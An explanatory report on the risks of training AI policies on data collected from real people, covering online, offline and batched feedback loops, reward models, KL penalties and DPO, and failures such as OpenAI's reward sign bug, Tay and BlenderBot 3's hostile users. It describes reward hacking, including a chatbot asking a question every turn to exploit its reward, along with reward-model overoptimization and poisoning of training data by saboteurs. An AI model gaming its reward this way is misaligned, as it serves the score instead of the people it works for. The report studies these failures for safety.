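# Safety of Collecting Human Data with AI Policies That May Not Yet Be Good

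## What does it mean to collect data with a policy that may not yet be good?

Many AI systems improve by learning from how people respond to them. A chatbot company shows a person two replies and records which one the person prefers. A tutoring program offers a hint and records whether the student then solves the problem. A hospital tries a rule for setting doses and records how patients fare. In each case, the developer has to expose people to the system before knowing whether it works well for them, because their responses are needed to find out. Some people may get a worse reply, hint or dose than the older system would have given them, and their responses may also be poor training data.

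The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose what to do or say in each situation. A *participant* is anyone whose interaction with a policy yields data, even if they do not know it. *Deployment* means putting one fixed version of a policy in front of participants, in a study or a product.

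### The loop

Code completion shows the process on a small scale. Cursor is a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and later renamed Grok Build, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports; its engineers described their methods under the old name. The editor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Its training, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, runs in a circle:

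1. The policy acts. The model reads the code and either displays a suggestion or displays nothing.
2. A person responds, by pressing the Tab key to accept the suggestion or by carrying on without it.
3. Software turns the response into a *reward signal*, the number that training tries to raise. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0.
4. Training changes the policy, making high-reward actions more probable and low-reward actions less so.
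5. The changed policy goes out to the next programmers, and their responses feed the next round.

The reward values in step 3 determine which suggestions the policy learns to show. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%, so training pushes the model to show only suggestions above that threshold. The company's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

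Step 4 depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. A model that always makes the same choice in the same situation produces no evidence about the alternatives. But companies have a reason to suppress exploration. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, point out that commercial language systems display only the output the model rates most likely, to avoid showing users inferior ones. Users then judge only that output, so no one learns how they would have judged another.

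Step 5 is needed because the method requires *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the same version of the policy that is being trained. The formula behind Tab's updates gives a correct estimate only for actions drawn from the current policy. After one update, every stored response comes from an older version, so the engineers must release the new version to users to collect new samples. For Tab, releasing a *checkpoint* (a saved version of the model) and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

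Cursor runs the same kind of loop for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the full cycle takes about five hours. They acknowledge that any update may be worse than the version it replaces in unexpected ways, and they run automated tests before each release. But they explain that such tests cannot replace users, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

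Each version of a policy is influenced by the data that earlier versions collected, and it affects the data that later versions will learn from. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) calls this behavioral feedback. Current parameters, stored data and the surrounding world all affect one another, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

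### Turning responses into rewards

A Tab key gives a clean yes or no. An essay or a summary does not, and a person cannot read the millions of outputs that training may generate. The usual remedy is a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgments to predict the reward of new outputs. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed paid labelers four outputs $y_0,\dots,y_3$ for the same input $x$ and asked for the best. They then fitted a scoring function $r$ so that the labeler's choice $b$ would be probable under

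$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

Using $r$, the policy could train on two million outputs, although people had supplied at most 60,000 comparisons. Its scores are only as good as those comparisons, and they become less trustworthy as the policy's outputs become less like those the labelers saw.

Ordinary conversation supplies neither keys nor ratings, but Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's follow-up message instead. They compute how probable each word fragment of the model's reply was, then compute it again with the follow-up message added to the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the training signal. For example, if a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains, the surplus words become less probable once the complaint is in the prompt,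 so training makes the model less likely to produce them. However, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one user message may imply several changes suited to different circumstances, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### Online, offline and batched collection

Developers can train a policy on human data in three ways. *Offline learning* uses only data already collected, and how far it can work depends on how much the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Online data collection* gathers new human data while the policy is training. In *batched data collection*, the developer gathers a large batch of data with a fixed policy, trains on it, and only then returns to people with the updated policy.

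Ziegler's team tried fully online collection, then recommended collecting data in batches instead. In the online setup, labelers worked through requests while the policy trained, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. A bug in any component broke the whole process. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the checks caught a careless labeler, some of that labeler's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The team's reasons concerned engineering and data quality, but the pause between batches is also useful for safety because it gives someone time to inspect a new policy before more people encounter it.

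Many later papers follow this pattern. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cycle of deploying an agent to people, updating the reward model, training a new agent and evaluating it. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches because updating a language model after every comparison would take too many resources. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a system that recomputes its tutoring policies at regular intervals as student records accumulate. The paper leaves continuous updating to future work.

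In practice, people use these labels loosely. Anthropic's researchers use "iterated online" for training in which they released new models to paid raters about once a week, while Cursor uses "online" and "real-time" for training cycles measured in hours. Both alternate between a fixed checkpoint and an update, so both are strictly batched, but the weekly schedule leaves much more time to inspect the results. Many companies add a further safeguard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a production design that trains on logged data, the stored records of what an earlier policy did and how people responded, and then tries the new version on a small share of live traffic. Kreutzer and colleagues argue for such caution because some user feedback is hostile, inappropriate or unrepresentative, and a system that updates on it directly can get worse.

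### Who the participants are

The risk an untested policy poses to a person depends on what they know about it, what they have at stake, and how easily they can leave.

Paid raters know that they are working on an unfinished system. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited raters through the labor platforms MTurk and Upwork. Some raters had the job of provoking harmful replies. The researchers warned them that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to ordinary helpful conversations. They also kept a chat channel open with a selected group of raters, and raised pay when raters reported that a slower model was reducing their earnings. Raters risk distress and poor pay more than bad advice, because the questions are seldom about their own lives. They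 can leave, but they lose the income if they do.

A study volunteer normally reads a description of the experiment beforehand and can withdraw at any time, but often brings a real problem to it and may act on the answer. Patients and students have more at stake, because a bad policy damages the treatment or lesson they came for. They may have a formal right to withdraw, but a patient depends on the clinic, and a pupil whose school assigns the tutoring software can hardly choose another.

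Ordinary users are the largest group and usually know the least. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, some without offering a way to opt out, and four appeared to include children's chats. Consumers rarely read such policies. Terms can also depend on the customer's plan. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company train on Free, Pro and Pro+ users' interactions with its coding assistant Copilot unless they opt out, but the change does not affect Business and Enterprise customers.

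An opt-out of this kind controls what happens to the record afterwards. The person still faces whichever version the company happens to be serving. Users can close the window, but that protects them only from faults they notice. (What developers owe participants beyond this, including consent, is a question of its own.)

### The price of finding out

A small calculation shows why some exposure to a worse policy is hard to avoid. Suppose the *baseline policy*, the one already in use, gives a reply that satisfies 70% of people, and a new reply may satisfy only 60%. The developer runs an *A/B test*, giving each person one reply or the other at random and comparing the results. By convention the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the replies are equally good, and should detect a true ten-point gap 80% of the time (its *power*). The number of people needed in each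 group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 350.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% conventions. If the new reply really is worse, about 140 of the 350 people who receive it will be dissatisfied, compared with 105 if they had received the old reply. The trial therefore leaves about 35 more people dissatisfied so that the developer can detect the difference, and one such trial in five will still miss it.

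Finding a smaller fault takes more people and leaves more of them badly served. The required group size grows with the inverse square of the gap, while the harm per person shrinks only in proportion to the gap. Detecting a reply that satisfies 50% of people takes about 90 people per group and leaves 18 extra people badly served, while detecting one that satisfies 68% takes about 8,400 per group and leaves nearly 170.

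The count also treats every failure alike, whether the reply was dull or told someone to stop taking a medicine. Rare, serious harms may not show up. If a reply injures one person in 10,000, the chance of seeing an injury in a group of 350 is about 3%.

A large product would collect a sample the size of this whole trial in a fraction of a second. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which is about 4,600 a second, or 25 million in an hour and a half. At that scale, the number of people who encounter a bad version depends far less on the sample size needed than on how widely the company releases it and how soon anyone checks the results.

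### Good data, harm during collection, and a safe result

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the data are good, whether collecting them harms participants, and whether the final policy is safe. A project can do well on one and badly on another.

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, measure data quality and participant safety separately. If a policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, they score its data by $g(\pi) = \max_a 1/\pi(a)$, where lower is better. The score depends on the least-tried action because that action's effect remains most uncertain. For safety, the policy's expected reward must reach a set fraction of the baseline's. A baseline that picks three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time has a score of 10. Picking the three with equal probability lowers the score to 3, the best possible, but ignores which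 actions serve people well. A common compromise in industry sends 95% of traffic to the baseline and spreads 5% at random over all the actions. This protects most participants but yields little data about rarely tried actions.

Anthropic's work on harmful replies produced informative data through an unpleasant task. Raters made over 40,000 comparisons, choosing the *more* harmful of two responses, and the data were useful because the models misbehaved. In OpenAI's summarization experiment, the task was harmless, but the comparisons didn't measure the quality the researchers wanted. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do.

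The safety of the finished policy depends on people and events that data collection may have missed. Bai and colleagues trust their reward scores to predict what users will prefer only if their raters represent those users well, and at one stage roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of the data. The records also omit some of a policy's effects. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives the example of a news recommender trained to get clicks. Editors may respond by writing more sensational headlines, and this will look like an improvement because the reward signal counts only clicks.

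## How far can a policy be trained without new contact with people?

Offline learning requires no new contact with people, but a better policy will usually have to take actions that are rare or absent in the existing data. The success of offline learning therefore depends on how the training method handles those actions.

### Why thin data mislead

Suppose a customer-service chatbot has 21 possible replies to a common complaint. It has given its usual reply 1,000 times and satisfied 600 customers. It has tried each of the other 20 replies only four times. In truth each of those 20 would satisfy half of all customers, so the usual reply is the best. But a reply that satisfies half of all customers has a 5 in 16 chance of satisfying at least three of any four, which gives it a recorded success rate of 75% or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 replies gets this lucky is

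$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 72%. A training method that picks the reply with the highest recorded rate will almost certainly pick one worse than the chatbot already uses, and will usually predict that this reply satisfies everybody.

Each of the 21 estimates is unbiased on its own. The error comes from taking the maximum, because the highest of many noisy estimates is probably inflated by chance. A chatbot that is still talking to customers soon corrects this. It gives the overrated reply, half the customers are unhappy, the estimate falls, and the chatbot switches to another reply. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, point out that such optimism is useful in ordinary reinforcement learning because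 it leads the policy to try the actions it has the least evidence about. Offline, the policy still favors those actions, but no new experience arrives to lower the estimates.

In a longer interaction the error also spreads backwards. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ by adding the immediate reward $r$ to the best value available in the next situation $s'$, averaged over the situations that may follow:

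$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the highest value estimate in the next situation is 1.0 but the true value is 0.6, then with $\gamma = 0.5$ the current action looks 0.2 better than it is, and part of that error carries back to the estimate for the action before it.

Researchers call the resulting failure *extrapolation error*. The policy comes to favor actions that are rare in the data or missing from it, based on value estimates that may be arbitrarily wrong. The neural network outputs an estimate even for an action with no recorded outcomes. A chatbot that builds its replies word by word from a vocabulary of 20,000 has far more untried actions than tried ones.

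### Learning from the logs of 40 chatbots

Jaques and colleagues studied this problem with real conversations. They trained over 40 dialogue models on film scripts and Reddit threads, put them on a website for people to chat with, and kept the logs. Their 2019 study used 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. For a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues had 46,061 pairs. They removed profanities, invalid inputs and one-character responses so that the models would not learn bad behavior from users, and trained on the remaining 45,179 pairs.

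The website had buttons for voting on replies, but people seldom pressed them, so the researchers computed rewards from the text afterwards. Some rewards depended on the user's next message, such as how positive it was or how many times it contained "ha" or "lol". Others depended only on what the bot said, such as whether it asked a question. In the follow-up, they tried 30 candidate rewards and trained on those that were higher for upvoted replies.

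To limit extrapolation error they trained the new policy to maximize

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, $q$ gives its probability under the new policy, and $p$ gives its probability under a language model pretrained on ordinary text. The second term is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the new policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, in this case the pretrained model. The constant $c$, set to 2 here, controls the penalty's weight relative to the reward. For a single word, the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the new policy gives it 0.5, the penalty is $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. With $c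 = 2$, the word must add 12.4 to the reward to offset this. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish that scores well only because the logs contain nothing like it.

They also made the value estimates pessimistic by using *dropout*, which switches off a random part of a neural network. They computed each estimate of future value five times, with a different part switched off each time, and kept the lowest. The five results should nearly agree where data are plentiful, so the lowest is close to the rest, but they should vary more where data are thin, which makes the lowest much lower. The customer-service example shows why pessimism helps. A reply with a true success rate of only 47% would still satisfy four customers out of four about 5% of the time. By the same standard, the usual reply's 600 successes in 1,000 imply a true rate of at least about 57%. A method that compares these two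 low estimates keeps the usual reply.

In the 2020 study's live test, 80 workers from the labor platform Mechanical Turk chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a total score between 5 and 35. Plain offline Q-learning scored 8.70. Adding dropout alone gave 9.38, a difference well within the margin of error. The best version with the KL penalty scored 12.18, but the pretrained model, with no reinforcement learning, scored 16.03.

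The KL penalty repaired much of the damage done by offline training, but raters still scored the bots below the pretrained model they started from. As intended, people showed more positive sentiment and laughed more with the KL-penalized bots than with the pretrained one. The largest loss was in diversity, where the rating fell from 4.05 to 2.65 because the bots repeated themselves. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, because the logs were small, the bots fell back on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The bot trained with plain Q-learning exploited the reward for questions by asking one every turn, at the maximum length of 30 words or punctuation marks, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

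The 2019 results show the same pattern. Ninety raters gave the KL-penalized bots total scores of about 14 to 14.7, compared with 11.91 for plain Q-learning. According to a footnote, the bots did not beat the pretrained model on quality. The 2020 paper's appendix repeats these scores and lists 18.59 for the pretrained model.

The project met its goal of not showing half-trained reinforcement learning policies to the public, but it still needed people. Users had to talk to 40 bots of varying quality to create the logs. The researchers also had to chat with three saved versions of each bot to choose among them, because they had no automatic measure of a good conversation.

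In one of their side experiments, they trained offline on records from a player that had mastered CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Plain Q-learning failed because an expert's records cover too few of the possible situations and moves. A company's logs have the same defect if its system always shows its best guess, which is likely to make them less useful for training.

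### What new human judgments added

Most language model developers train policies on a reward model's scores, which adds a second source of extrapolation error because the policy drifts away from the outputs that people judged. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy to score well on the first model and checked its outputs with the second. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, so some of the apparent improvement came from errors specific to the first model.

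A KL penalty slows the policy's drift into unfamiliar text. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\rho(y|x))$ from the reward, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward gives each output a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. They scaled the reward $r$ to have a standard deviation of 1 over the original model's outputs. If one output's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the original model by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used for news summaries. A weaker penalty gives the policy more room to improve, but also lets it produce more text of a kind on which nobody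 has checked the reward model.

The other remedy is to ask people about the new outputs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that showing labelers only the original model's samples "performed poorly" for summarization. When two policies were each trained with 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the summaries of the one trained with fresh samples for 64% of Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. The policy trained without them often made false statements about the source. For the simpler task of continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style, fresh samples made no difference, and 5,000 labels were enough either way.

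These comparisons are rough because, as Ziegler and colleagues warn, training runs vary and repeating them with human labelers was too expensive. The gap they found on an automatic measure of summary quality may therefore be largely noise. Neither fresh labels nor a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the reward's sign, and the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text.

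Three years later, Anthropic ran a more careful experiment. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models failed at high scores because the models had been trained on few excellent replies. They therefore released their best policies to crowdworkers every week, and retrained both the reward model and the policy on the old and new comparisons combined. They served several versions at once because this kind of training tends to make a policy's replies more alike. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the earlier, fixed data.

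The researchers caution that the newer models in that comparison had about 20% more data and better training settings. So they ran a controlled test, for helpfulness only, with about 44,000 comparisons and identical settings on each side. One policy learned from the original data. The other learned from an even mixture of original data, data from the weekly policies, and data from an intermediate method in which an early reward model picked the best of several replies. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so dataset size and settings can't be the whole explanation. The test does not isolate the effect of the weekly policies, which supplied only a third of the mixture.

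### Fresh samples without fresh people

Both companies changed two things at once by having the current policy write the replies and having people judge them. A developer can do the first without the second. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the judge in an online method may be a human annotator or a reward model. If a reward model trained on old labels scores the new replies, the policy gets fresh data throughout training and no person sees those replies. Papers on language models often call this "online" too, so a finding that online training beats offline training may not show whether anyone needs to interact with the new policy.

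The usual offline method in these comparisons is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on stored pairs of replies without building a reward model. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. This formula depends only on replies that appear in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a case with three possible replies to prove how badly this can go. Here is a version with numbers. The reference policy gives the first two replies half the time each and never gives the third, and raters like the first two equally. A new policy that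 gives them 10% of the time each, and the third reply 80% of the time, has exactly the same DPO loss as the reference policy. Both ratios in the formula have fallen to 0.2, and the difference between their logarithms is still zero. DPO has no reason to avoid a policy that mostly gives a reply nobody has ever judged.

Anyone who draws a few samples from that policy will see the third reply. A KL penalty computed on those samples is infinite because the reference policy gives the third reply a probability of zero. A computer can calculate the penalty without human judgment by running the new policy and looking up two probabilities.

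Song and colleagues generalize this in terms of *coverage*, which is how well the data represent the replies a policy might give. DPO can guarantee good results only if the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ stays below some constant for *every* possible policy. A method that samples from the current policy and applies a KL penalty needs this only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to that constant times the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the old data. Coverage seldom fails outright, because a real language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. But the constant can be so large, even for policies close to the reference, that the guarantee is of little use.

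One hybrid method trains DPO on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples. On Reddit summaries, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the share of comparisons won from 44% to 50%, as judged by GPT-4, and kept the model closer to the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimization to a mismatch between old data and new behavior, which also affects offline reinforcement learning. Its method reweights the stored replies to estimate the effect of training on the policy's own outputs.

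### How large the gap is now

Most training on human preferences still uses data that developers collected once from fixed policies, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds that fully online training beats offline DPO by a wide margin, on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Refreshing the samples less often worked nearly as well as fully online training, so a developer might not have to redeploy as often.

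Other results are less favorable to on-policy data. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) concludes that such data help mainly where an answer is right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in tasks such as creative writing. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a base model did better when trained on replies from a much stronger model than on its own, while models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with their own replies. The quality of the replies can evidently matter more than which model wrote them, at least early in training.

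The claim that fresh samples help when a reward model judges them is also puzzling. That model learned about people's preferences only from the old labels, so its judgments of new replies cannot add information about people. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran an experiment to find where the advantage comes from. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and compared three ways of training a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same starting labels. These were ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and their own method, DP3O. Iterative DPO trained a separate preference model on the labels and used it to judge fresh samples over three rounds. DP3O also trained a preference model, but used it only to attach probabilities to the stored pairs, with no fresh samples. The researchers then repeated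 the test with some of the labels flipped at random.

| Method | Fresh samples | Win rate, no labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | no | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With no labels flipped, DP3O closed half the gap without sampling any new replies, so the separate preference model evidently accounts for much of the iterative method's success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model is less prone to fitting wrong labels. When they trained on randomly flipped labels, a DPO-style model memorized them all, while the separate preference model could not and did no better than chance.

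The last column matters more for safety. When nearly half the labels were wrong, iterative DPO did far worse than either offline method, and its results fell with every round, from 19% to 13% to 11%. Each round trains the next policy on the preference model's verdicts as if they were correct, and nobody in the loop can notice when they are wrong. Real labels are rarely that bad, but the labelers in OpenAI's summarization project agreed with the researchers' own choices less than half the time on questions with four options.

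New human judgments do carry new information, and the best recent estimate of their value comes from a simulation. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of nine billion parameters on choices between pairs of replies. A much larger reward model, itself trained on real human feedback, made the choices. One policy learned offline from 200,000 choices between the original model's replies. Another updated after every 64 choices and asked about the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. It matched the offline policy with fewer than 20,000. (Their forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation from these curves.)

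No people interacted with these policies, so the experiment shows how useful fresh judgments could be but not how collecting them would affect people. With real raters, the offline method would need ten times as many judgments as the faster method, but all of them would concern replies from one fixed model that the developer could inspect beforehand. The faster method would show raters replies from a policy that changes every 64 choices. Asghari and colleagues also found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. If people had been making the choices, they would have been reading the collapsed policy's replies. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

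Even unlimited fresh sampling has limits. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, observes that fresh sampling reveals mistakes in how a policy ranks the replies it tends to give, but does little for good replies it hardly ever produces. Someone has to make the policy try those replies, and if the old labels don't cover them, only people can tell the developer whether they are good.

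## What goes wrong inside the collection loop?

Each time a developer collects new judgments from people, a person's opinion of a reply passes through several steps before it changes the policy. The person has to respond honestly and with some care, software has to turn the response into the right number, and training has to push that number in the right direction. An error at any step carries over into the next round.

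### A reversed sign

The worst output in OpenAI's 2019 experiments came from a programming mistake. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a cheerful style. Training maximized the reward $r$ minus the KL penalty $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, so the policy $\pi$ should have learned to write cheerful text that was fairly probable under the original model $\rho$. But a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty.

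Reversing the sign of the whole formula would have done little harm. Training would then maximize $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which favors text that the original model would almost never write. The result would be gibberish. Even without a reversal, a model that the team trained with no penalty wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The second reversal, inside the penalty, cancels the first one there and leaves

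$$-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho).$$

Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug only in words, but this arrangement fits what they saw. The penalty still kept the text fluent, while the reward was now highest for the text raters liked least.

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Because training was reversed, the model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the story opened innocently. Raters could not correct this by rating accurately, since their low ratings taught the reward model to give such text low scores, and the reversed training pushed the model toward text with low scores.

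The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Their online training design included a check that could have exposed it much sooner. Labelers regularly compared two outputs from the current policy with two from the original model, which gave a running estimate of how often the current policy beat the original. This estimate helps only if a person or program acts on it during the run. OpenAI later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop training.

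### Hostile participants

Training can also go wrong when the code is correct, because some participants deliberately supply bad examples. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. The evidence that users taught Tay to misbehave is weaker than its reputation suggests. In many of the offensive tweets, Tay was repeating a phrase because a user had told it to, and the public does not know whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay learned it.

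Meta's BlenderBot 3 is a much better documented case. Meta put this 175-billion-parameter chatbot, which could search the internet, on a public website in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the precautions. The site admitted only adults in the United States who accepted its terms. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. The model did not learn during conversations. Meta planned to train it later in large batches, so a hostile user could contaminate the data but not change the model the next visitor used.

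The deployment produced over 353,000 conversations and 6.2 million messages that users had agreed to share. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 227,637 of these conversations, from the first 15 weeks, and classed about 30% of participants and 26% of conversations as adversarial or toxic. A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (about 23 messages), and one was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. Xu and colleagues call this threshold "relatively arbitrary". The 30% must include people who tested the bot once or twice out of curiosity, as well as people who set out to abuse it.

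Publicity also affected how much hostility the bot received. Before the launch, Meta tried the bot on a small group recruited through advertisements and saw far less hostility. After the news coverage, many visitors came to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A quiet pilot can therefore underestimate how much abuse a public release will attract.

Paid crowdworkers judged a sample of the bot's replies, and found 0.6% inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, although all of these replies had passed the safety checks. The overall rate was 1.1%, which implies roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies among the 2.76 million in the 15 weeks. Users flagged only 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers considered almost half of those good. Even if all the other flags were correct, users reported only about 4% of the inappropriate replies.

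Users could also give a thumbs up, or a thumbs down for other reasons. Three crowdworkers judged each reply in a sample from every category, and the majority decided:

| User's reaction | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
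| Down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A thumbs up adds little information, because crowdworkers approved of most other replies too. A thumbs down is more informative, but crowdworkers often disagreed with it. Users' hostility explains little of this disagreement. Crowdworkers judged 50% of the replies flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 44% in standard ones. Most people who abused the bot apparently still gave honest feedback.

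### Filtering out sabotage

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) tested ways to remove sabotage from training data. The researchers trained a model on 200 labeled examples, about ten per simulated user, to recognize unsafe messages. When all the users were honest, the model misclassified 4% of new messages. When half the users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

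Their filters split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the rest of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels. A single disagreement proves little, because the model makes mistakes too, but several from the same person are strong evidence. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. An honest user will disagree with it on 20% of labels, while a saboteur who flips 80% of labels will disagree on

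$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%.$$

If each person supplies ten labels, dropping everyone with five or more disagreements removes about 94% of saboteurs and 3% of honest users. The best filter that Ju and colleagues tried dropped suspicious users first, then the remaining users' suspicious labels. It cut the error rate to 12%. A filter that judged each label separately got 19%, and removing exactly the saboteurs' bad labels would have given 8%.

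The filters failed against users who sent only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a model to recognize, and labeled them all safe. Training without a filter gave an error rate of 21% in this case, and five of the six filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. This weakness matters in practice because chatbot users do not label their own messages. Ju and colleagues point out that the BlenderBot data treat every user message as safe by default, so unsafe messages there are also labeled safe. In that data, filters that considered all of a user's messages still detected bad ones better than other filters did.

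Filtering users' votes helped only slightly when Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot's reward model. Trained on 94,428 votes from users, the model predicted whether a reply was good with 80.7% accuracy. Removing users whose votes disagreed too often with predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on only 22,928 judgments from crowdworkers gave 88.8%. Crowdworkers also labeled the test data, which favors a model trained on their judgments, but the difference is large.

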